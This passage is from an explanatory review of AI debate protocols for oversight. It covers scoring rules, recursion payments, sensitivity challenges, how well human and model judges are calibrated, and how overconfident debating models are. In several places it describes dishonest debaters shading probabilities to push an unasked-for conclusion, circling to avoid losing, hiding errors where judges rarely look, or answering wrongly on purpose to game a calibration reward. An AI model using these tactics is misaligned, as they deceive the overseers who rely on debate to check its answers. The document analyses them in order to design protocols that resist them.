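4. If Bob stops it, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of yeses is close enough to her number. Otherwise Bob wins.
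5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last draw decides it.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment. Alice leaves out a study and gives a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Bob stops the debate, and human raters look at the study. If almost exactly 75% of them see the flaw, Alice wins. If 95% see it, she loses because her estimate was too low. She would also lose if she said 95% and only 75% saw it.

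Alice's allowed error depends on a number K, which measures how much errors in individual steps can affect the final answer. If every probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer is off by at most Kε. The allowed error is 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is 1/600, so Alice wins the dispute about the study only if between 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters see a flaw.

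To measure a share this precisely, the protocol uses 192d² log 100 answers, or about 20 million when K = 1. These constants come from a proof, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce them. But even an ordinary poll would need about 260,000 answers for a margin of error of 1/600. In practice, a developer would have to use a much looser tolerance or a model trained to imitate the raters.

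In the theorem, the number of human answers the judge needs is of order K² and, for a given K, doesn't depend on how many steps the argument has. However, K can grow with the length of the argument. If 60 steps are all necessary, K can be as high as 60, which shrinks the tolerance to 1/36,000 and multiplies the number of answers by 3,600 compared with K = 1.

In return, the protocol favors the honest side. If following the instructions would give a yes more than two-thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of debates whatever Bob does. If it would give a yes less than one-third of the time, Alice wins at most 2/5 of debates against an honest Bob, even if she has unlimited computing power. A developer who wants 95% reliability can take the majority result of about 65 debates. Only the debates that Bob stops require human answers.

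Unlike a proper scoring rule, which penalizes every exaggeration on average, this test penalizes Alice only for errors larger than the tolerance, and then she loses everything. She can therefore shade all her numbers slightly in the same direction. The tolerance is small enough that this barely affects the final answer, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use the shading for another purpose. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice might shade her numbers to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked her to assess. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge her average error over many recent steps, since a consistent bias shows up in an average even when each number passes on its own. The judge then has to check all of those steps instead of one.

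As with any score based on a human verdict, Alice does best when her number forecasts what people will say, whether or not they are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work when judges are wrong about some of the questions.

The protocol requires both debaters to be able to work through the whole argument and predict human answers accurately at every step. The argument must also be one that a person could check in full, given enough time. These requirements narrow the range of problems the protocol can handle. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for no longer assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

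### Paying to continue

Barnes and Christiano introduced stakes to stop debates from repeating themselves. Each round of their recursive debates ended with one debater choosing the next claim to examine. If a coin toss decided which debater chose, a dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could assess.

One proposed solution is recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next claim. If both will, the protocol picks one of them at random.

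Giving up points to continue a debate is some evidence of confidence, because a bluffing debater has less reason to invite a closer look. If a win is worth 1 point and continuing takes away 0.05, a debater should continue whenever it expects that to raise its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. The evidence is rough because the judge learns that the expected gain is above that level, but not how far above.

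The payment also determines how much exaggeration goes unchallenged. For the earlier claim that is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater expects to gain 0.086 under the difference in logarithmic scores if its rival says 99.99%, so a challenge is worthwhile at any payment below that amount. If the payment is 0.01, the rival can say anything up to about 99.4% without making a challenge worthwhile. Recursion payments therefore work best alongside the 2020 scoring rule, as Barnes and Christiano used them, rather than in place of it.

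The payment is hard to set because it also deters honest debaters that are unsure where a flaw lies. Against the earlier obfuscated argument with 1,024 claims, the honest debater would have to make ten payments, halving the argument each time, for about a 0.1% chance of reaching the one false claim. If a win is worth 1 point, the search is worthwhile only if each payment is below 0.0001 points. With payments that small, a dishonest debater could go around in circles for 10,000 rounds before its payments added up to the value of a win. No payment would both stop the circling quickly and keep the honest debater searching.

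Paul Christiano suggested a more ambitious use of stakes in *Of arguments and wagers* (2014). In his example, Alice and Bob disagree, and each wants to convince Judy, who has little time. Before Judy listens to them, they bet on which of them she would agree with after hearing their arguments. If they accept the same odds, Judy can adopt those odds as her own probability and skip the argument.

Suppose instead that each debater thinks they have a 60% chance of convincing Judy. She can charge each of them 30 points for a ticket that pays 50 points if its owner wins. She collects 60 points and pays out 50, whoever wins. If a point stands for a minute of her time, the 10 points she keeps cover ten minutes of listening. The debaters can bet on smaller claims within the argument in the same way, so Judy hears only the claims they disagree about most.

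Unlike a recursion payment, these bets produce a probability, but it is the probability that Judy will be convinced, so it has the same weakness as any score based on the judge's verdict. Christiano also notes that both debaters will accept slightly bad odds to convince her, which makes small bets unreliable. Larger bets reduce this problem but make the result depend more on luck. For an argument with 100 similar claims, he suggests staking no more than about a tenth of the total points on each.

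### Making it cheap to concede

A debater that has lost the argument but can still win the debate has no reason to stop arguing. The scoring described earlier, from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* by Abram Demski, is meant to change this. A debater gains 1 point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge, loses 2 points if the opponent then rebuts it, and loses nothing by conceding.

In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend $100. One AI system suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, which leaves both systems at −1. The second system then concedes. If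 only winning counted, it would do better to invent another objection.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward. Let s be the chance that a rebuttal stands, either because the opponent can't answer it or because the debate ends first. If we ignore later moves, a penalty of 1 point gives an average score of

1 − (1 − s) = s,

which is never negative, so a debater should always say something, however weak. With a penalty of 2 points, the average is

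1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1,

which is positive only when s is above one-half. This is a threshold penalty like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers. The smaller penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0, and Demski's corresponds to 50%. To require confidence t, the penalty would have to be 1/(1 − t), or 4 points for a threshold of 75%. A concession therefore reveals only that the debater doesn't expect its best rebuttal to stand.

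Because the two scores don't add up to zero, both debaters can be honest without either losing. Demski points out that a developer who could detect lying inside a model could then penalize the lying directly. That would be harder in an ordinary debate, because one side often has to defend a falsehood. However, honest debaters would concede almost immediately, leaving few examples for training them to handle long disputes.

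Vojtech Kovarik argued that debates should stay zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it makes both sides lose. More generally, debaters may not point out each other's errors when both can gain by avoiding a dispute.

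In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned whether Demski's scoring achieved anything that zero-sum scoring couldn't. Demski wanted to prevent a dishonest debater from arguing forever. Shah replied that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. But if honest arguments eventually leave the opponent with no convincing reply, zero-sum scoring already rewards them.

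Shah also thought the new scoring could make things worse, because the first debater might lie and the second might concede, expecting the liar to rebut any honest objection. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, avoidable only if the chance of a successful dishonest rebuttal always stayed below 50%, the same threshold as in the calculation above. The post has since been edited to acknowledge that it doesn't give much of an argument for preferring scores that aren't zero-sum. Demski still hopes that training could favor honesty because dishonest rebuttals are harder to find, even if they always exist.

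### Challenging the shape of the argument

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol removes probabilities altogether. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Bob can then win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors could overturn it. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After d levels, a person judges a single basic claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

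For example, suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them, or 66, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so she has wrongly marked at least 17 of the 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 (about 1/4) chance of exposing her, and Bob doesn't need to know which ones she got wrong. If a judge could assess the papers directly, reading ten of the 66 at random would give a better than 95% chance of finding an error.

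Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn that majority, so a random pick from the 50 might have only a 1/50 chance of exposing a lie, and the judge would have to read 48 papers to have a 95% chance. If the protocol limits the sensitivity to 4, Bob can win by pointing out that the count is too sensitive, without anyone reading a paper.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number they show is equivalent to ρ, the stability of an argument in prover-estimator debate. It is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50 papers. For any argument that passes the test, they show how Bob can set the probability of picking each subclaim so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With a majority vote, he gives every paper marked true the same chance. For other arguments, he may have to give a higher chance to subclaims that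 more of the argument depends on.

If the main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of continuing with a false subclaim. The chance that Alice's lie reaches the human judge is therefore at least 1/ρ^d, or 1/16 when ρ = 4 and d = 2. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. Running the debate 47 times gives a 95% chance of catching one. The person judges only 47 of the 9,801 (99 × 99) basic claims that the full argument could contain.

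Honesty is also a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning a debater does best by being honest whatever its opponent does. If Alice's claim is true and she can defend it with a suitable argument, she wins however Bob plays. If it is false, Bob almost always wins by following his fixed rule for picking subclaims, provided they repeat the debate often enough. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues therefore expect their protocol to be easier to train.

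Their guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it applies to every question, not just on average. But like prover-estimator debate, the protocol doesn't help with long proofs in which every step is necessary.

The lower bound that Li and colleagues prove leaves little room for a better protocol that can only ask people for judgments. Suppose that Bob is honest, that he and the judge can see the entire argument, and that they ask m questions between them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, some set of basic claims would overturn the conclusion if false, yet Bob and the judge have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any claim in that set. A dishonest Alice could hide her errors there. To be right 95% of the time, Bob and the judge therefore need at least 0.9ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, that is 15, compared with the 47 that the protocol uses. The bound holds for each argument,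 not just for specially constructed ones.

Getting around this limit would require another kind of access to human judgment. The best-known results of this kind in computer science work by examining the code of the program that gives the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person.

### What each design demands

| Design | What a debater commits to | What the judge does | What the debaters need |
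|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A probability at every step | Tests one number, if the opponent challenges it | The ability to check the whole argument and predict human answers |
| Recursion payments | Part of its score | Assesses the claim where the debate ends | A good idea of which branch contains the flaw |
| Free concessions | A rebuttal, or nothing | Rules on every move | Honest rebuttals that usually stand |
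| Sensitivity protocol | True or false for each subclaim | Rules on one basic claim per debate | For Alice, the right answers; for Bob, an understanding of how they fit together |

Saving the judge's time can mean more work for the debaters. In the example with 9,801 basic claims, the simple version of doubly-efficient debate needs one human judgment, but Bob may have to check all 9,801 claims to find the error. The sensitivity protocol needs 47 human judgments, and Bob doesn't have to check any claims himself. This is why the lower bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's.

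*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debaters had unlimited computing power, the judge would need to check only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling n adds only a fixed number of places to check. Real debaters can't play perfectly, so for them finding the flaw is often the harder part.

The sensitivity protocol also depends on a reliable judge. Its proof treats the person's answer to a basic claim as correct by definition. If the person makes a mistake 2% of the time, an honest Alice has a 61% chance of losing at least one of 47 debates. The developer would then have to compare her loss rate with a liar's, which takes more debates. Doubly-efficient debate at least allows for people who disagree.

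### What is lost without probabilities

The sensitivity protocol gives an honest debater no way to say it is unsure of some subclaims. Suppose Alice is right that most of the 99 papers support her claim, but each of the 66 she marks as supporting it has a 10% chance of being wrong. She is almost certainly right overall, yet she loses one debate in ten because Bob happens to pick a paper she marked wrongly. A liar would lose about one in four. With a second level of subclaims and the same 10% error rate at the bottom, a liar loses only about 14% of debates and an honest Alice loses 10%, so the judge would need hundreds of debates to tell them apart.

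The result is also harder to use than a probability. If Alice survives 47 debates, the judge knows that a lie would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that she is lying also depends on how likely the judge thought that was beforehand. If the judge thought lying and honesty were equally likely, the chance that she is lying is now at most about 5%. If the judge thought she was 90% likely to be lying, it could still be as high as 31%. To decide how far to trust an answer, a developer therefore needs an independent estimate of how often models lie on such questions.

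Alice could try to express her doubts by leaving out her weakest evidence. Suppose 55 of her 66 papers are each 98% likely to be sound and the other 11 are each 50% likely. If she marks only the 55 as supporting her claim, her chance of losing on a randomly picked paper falls from 10% to 2%. But six errors would then overturn her majority. This raises the sensitivity from about 4 to about 9, and Bob can win by objecting to that. If she could state probabilities, she could include all 66 papers, giving 98% to the strong ones and 50% to the weak ones.

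## How are judges scored, and does debate leave them better calibrated?

The judge's confidence matters at least as much as the debaters' own, because many training schemes use it as the debaters' reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, this way. The model wrote two versions of a speech for the same side, and a judge model produced a confidence score for that side after each version of the debate. Training then pushed the debater toward the speech with the higher score.

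The size of the push depended on the judge's numbers. If the judge's confidence was r₁ after one speech and r₂ after the other, training aimed to make the debater prefer the first speech with probability

1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

For confidences of 70% and 50%, this value is 80%. If an overconfident judge gives 95% instead of 70%, it rises to 96%. The judge's miscalibration therefore changes what the debater learns, even if the judge favors the right side.

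### What judges and debaters earn

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human judges a logarithmic score with a charge for time:

log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. With base-2 logarithms, scores are in bits. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, before any penalty for continuing the debate.

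The charge doesn't depend on p, so the judge still does best by reporting an honest final probability. But the judge can have a reason to misreport during the debate, although Michael and colleagues conclude otherwise. The debaters see the judge's interim probabilities, which don't count toward the score, so a judge could pretend to lean one way to make the other side produce its best evidence.

Each debater's score is log₂ of the final probability the judge gives to its answer. Debaters get no penalty for longer debates, because such a penalty would give a debater that expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

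Unlike the 2018 game, this isn't zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50%, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. If the judge ends at 90% for one side, the total is −3.47. The logarithm also rewards caution. An argument that is equally likely to leave the judge at 90% or 10% scores −1.74 on average, so a debater scores better by leaving the judge at 50%. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a debater with the logarithm as its reward, and it won only 41% of its debates against one rewarded with the judge's confidence without the logarithm.

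### When to ask for another round

A calibrated judge who is p sure of an answer expects a score of −H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the next round has some chance c of settling the question and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected benefit is c × H(p), so it is worth paying for when c is above 0.05/H(p).

| Judge's confidence | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Chance of settling the question that justifies a round |
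|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 62% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | No chance is high enough |

Michael and colleagues set the charge at 0.05 after pilot debates. They reasoned that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. Going from 90% to 92% improves the expected score by 0.067 bits. But judges can't expect a round to raise their confidence on average, because if they did, they should already be more confident. A more realistic round might raise it to 92% five times out of six and lower it to 80% one time in six. That round improves the expected score by only 0.014 bits, which is less than the charge, so the judge should stop.

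The charge for each round does more harm when the judge is overconfident. A judge who is 99% sure, but should be 90% sure, will continue only if another round has at least a 62% chance of settling the question, when an 11% chance would be enough. In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not respond to their latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges also took their own effort into account. They propose requiring an extra round in these cases or paying more for a correct answer.

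### How often human judges are right

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, and both could show the judge short, verified quotes. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

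*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but had GPT-4-Turbo do the arguing. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The main test collected 953 judgments from 21 people.

The judges in these two studies knew nothing about the stories, so they had no opinions to overcome. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues also chose judges by their prior beliefs in their October 2026 experiment, but each person judged only one debate.

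| Study | Debaters | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Use of judges' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Calibration error |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | Brier score and calibration curve |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% | Brier score and calibration curve |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | Filtering out unsure judgments |

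Debate has an advantage of about ten percentage points in every row, which is surprisingly consistent for such different questions. But the comparison is with an adviser who argues for a falsehood half the time, and an ordinary AI system may be more honest. The advantage also seems to depend on how skilled the debaters are. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy.

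Among Rahman and colleagues' judges, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical participants. Consultancy raised it by five points for skeptics but lowered it by more than seven for the mainstream group. When a wrong adviser contradicted judges who had started out right, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges but by only 5 among skeptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

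### Whether their confidence matches

To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' final answers into confidence bands ten percentage points wide and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. With GPT-4 arguing, it was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. Even perfectly calibrated judges would show an error of several hundredths in samples this small (154 human debates and 96 consultancies), so the lower error for human debate is suggestive but not firm.

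Judges' calibration was worst at high confidence, where errors are penalized most. In every condition, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%. In human debates, those who ended at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, debate judges tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were overconfident.

Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by saying 50% and stopping at once. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the time penalty, but that penalty is at most 0.20 for an average of four rounds. If these judges had said 74% every time, matching their actual accuracy, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. So they lost at least 0.21 bits by varying their confidence as they did. Debate judges lost less, at least 0.12 bits by the same measure, but they too would have scored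 better by always stating their actual accuracy.

Khan and colleagues' judges were instead underconfident in debate. One likely reason is that the interface capped confidence at 95%, which ruled out the near-certainty that hurt judges in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues also found lower Brier scores for debate and describe this as better calibration. However, Brier scores also improve with accuracy, so a lower score alone doesn't establish better calibration.

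In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335. If they had always reported those percentages as their confidence, they would have scored 0.210 and 0.240. The difference in accuracy therefore accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.104 gap. The rest comes from confidence that fit the answers better after debate. After consultancy, judges did worse than if they had reported 50% confidence every time, which scores 0.25.

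Debate still left these judges overconfident, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 10 points after debate and 20 after consultancy. The study's confidence scale is also a weakness. It ran from 0 to 100, and the calibration analysis treats the ratings as probabilities, but with only two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% sure of the one they chose. A judge who gave a rating of 30 probably meant "not very sure" rather than "probably wrong".

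### Keeping only the confident judgments

A judge's confidence can be useful to a developer even if it isn't calibrated. It only has to discriminate, meaning that confident judgments are right more often than hesitant ones. The developer can then keep the confident judgments and discard the rest or send them to an expert.

In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, 65% of judgments had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 61.3% of the time across two of their debate conditions. Their accuracy was 74.0% when they reported confidence of at least 75 on a 100-point scale. It was 75.0% when they reported at least 85, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold.

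The last figure also suggests overconfidence. If a rating of 85 means an 85% chance of being right, these judges were at least ten points too confident. They may not have meant their ratings as probabilities, since the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Carro and colleagues' main finding, that people correct their judgments through debate, is about accuracy rather than calibration.

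### Training a model to judge

Human judgments are too slow and expensive to supply a reward for every training debate, so developers need model judges. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts as their human judges and found it consistently overconfident. Swapping the positions of the two answers sometimes made it reverse its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

The judge in Khan and colleagues' study also agreed with consultants too readily. Arnesen and colleagues note that it agreed with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time. Consultants are right half the time by design, so a judge that agrees with them 90% of the time can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the arguments are. Khan and colleagues had reported that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. The judge's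 readiness to agree made the consultancy result almost inevitable. Julian Michael makes the same criticism in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The criticism doesn't affect the result for human judges.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better judge before training any debaters:

1. They collected the human judgments from the Michael and Khan studies, covering both debates and consultancies.
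2. They trained GPT-4-Turbo to predict these judgments, including how confident the person was.
3. They ignored the confidence that the trained model wrote out and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next word. This turned out to be better calibrated.

Before training, the model's probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, and it sided with consultants 72% of the time. After training, it was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds.

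This judge was still more accurate after debate than after consultancy, answering correctly 77% of the time compared with 68%, averaged over the stages of training. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training the consultants made no clear difference. However, the judge was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers and couldn't see each other's speeches. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides, and little from rebuttal.

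These later results cover only accuracy. The judge had learned from transcripts by people and GPT models, and its calibration on those may not carry over to a new debater. There was some sign of this with consultants. Before the Llama consultant was trained to persuade, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, while a calibrated judge would have done so about half the time. A developer who uses a judge's confidence as a reward should therefore keep checking that confidence against known answers as the debaters change.

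### Weak judges as a source of rewards

Most other work on model judges has measured only accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Rahman and colleagues don't report whether the simulated judges were also better calibrated.

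Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with human judges is uneven because the larger models began with far more correct answers and so had fewer mistakes to correct. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, but a model following an instruction may not respond to evidence as a mistaken person would.

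In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weak judge can tell if a stronger model's answer is right, which a developer needs to know to set a reward. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. In debate, a critic also stated whether it agreed. Neither the stronger model nor the critic had to argue for something it thought was false, so consultancy was a fairer baseline than in the human studies.

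The judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. Accuracy would overstate the performance of a judge that approves everything. If 74% of the answers are right, such a judge is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 43%.

The table shows the gain from debate for each pair of models. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

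| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
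| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

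Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. Wrong approvals are the more useful error to reduce, because they train the model to repeat wrong answers. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in these three pairs, so one critique per answer may be enough when the aim is only to label the answer.

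Elasky and colleagues' judges gave only a verdict of right or wrong, so the study can't measure their calibration. A developer who used these verdicts as rewards would give full credit to any wrong answer the judge accepted, even if the judge was barely convinced. Calibrated probabilities would allow partial credit, but none of these experiments tests whether a weak judge's probabilities are good enough for that.

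## Are debating models overconfident, and does training correct it?

Debating models usually overrate their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten language models. Each model privately rated its chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 72.9 at the start to 83.3 at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance.

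Policy questions have no answer key, but overconfidence in debates about them can still be measured. Each debate has only one winner, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, however good the debaters are and however the judge decides. The chances these models stated added up to about 146% at the start and 167% at the end. If both sides say 83.3%, their Brier scores average 0.36 (lower is better). If both said 50%, they would average 0.25.

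The increase in confidence during the debate is also a mistake. Each round gives both models new evidence about who is ahead, which should raise one side's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's. Average confidence should therefore have stayed level, but it rose by ten points.

This check can show that two opponents' ratings are too high together, but not which of them is wrong. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the debates, so a model on that side could reasonably have said 70%, and its opponent should then have said 30%. The ratings also estimate the chance of winning rather than the chance that a claim is true, so they don't directly measure the probabilities that a scoring rule for claims would use. A model could have accurate beliefs about the facts and still overrate how well it argued them.

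A model debating a copy of itself is no more capable than its opponent, yet the models' average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50 and rose to 57.1.

This overconfidence doesn't look like bluffing, because a debater gains by sounding too sure only if someone hears it, and these ratings were private. The models also hadn't been rewarded in training for winning these debates. A proper scoring rule removes a debater's reason to exaggerate, but a model that sincerely misjudges its chances also has to learn to judge them better.

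### Confidence in a model's own work

One possible cause of overconfidence is that models favor their own writing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the same answer when a user appears to have supplied it. Across six open models, confidence was up to 26% higher for the model's own answers. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A developer could try this in debate by asking a model to rate its own speech as if someone else had given it.

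The ten models in the debate experiment date from 2025 or earlier. More recent models have rated their own programming work, which is a different task but tests self-assessment in a similar way. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on hidden tests by an average of 20 percentage points. They often predicted about 80% whether or not the program worked.

Of the next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, and on several runs it predicted scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points, but on one pair of runs both models predicted around 70% and scored 7% and 14.5%. These two models gave their predictions in a separate turn after finishing the work, while the older pair gave theirs in the same turn, so the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may not be due to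 the model alone. A developer shouldn't assume that a new model errs in the same direction as the last one.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their past successes and failures within the conversation. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, but some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. The models were risk-averse, so even a modest drop in overconfidence led them to make far fewer risky decisions.

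### Paying for right answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and neither does claiming to be sure of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. The model receives

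1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its actual confidence. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be right.

The point for a correct answer is essential whenever a model chooses its own answer. If the model were scored only on the Brier score, it could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. A debater that picks which answer to defend could do this, but the estimator in prover-estimator debate can't, because the prover chooses the claims.

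The calibration penalty must also be small enough that the model can't earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under every rule. The table shows the average reward for an honest report at three levels of confidence, and a negative entry means the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

| Reward | 30% sure | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
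| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

The logarithmic score deters false near-certainty better than the Brier score, but here it would lead a model to give up on any question where its chance of being right is below about 65%. The Brier score never does this if its weight is 1 or less.

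Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
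|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate, both on similar questions and on the other sets, which happens when a model reports 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the penalty cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

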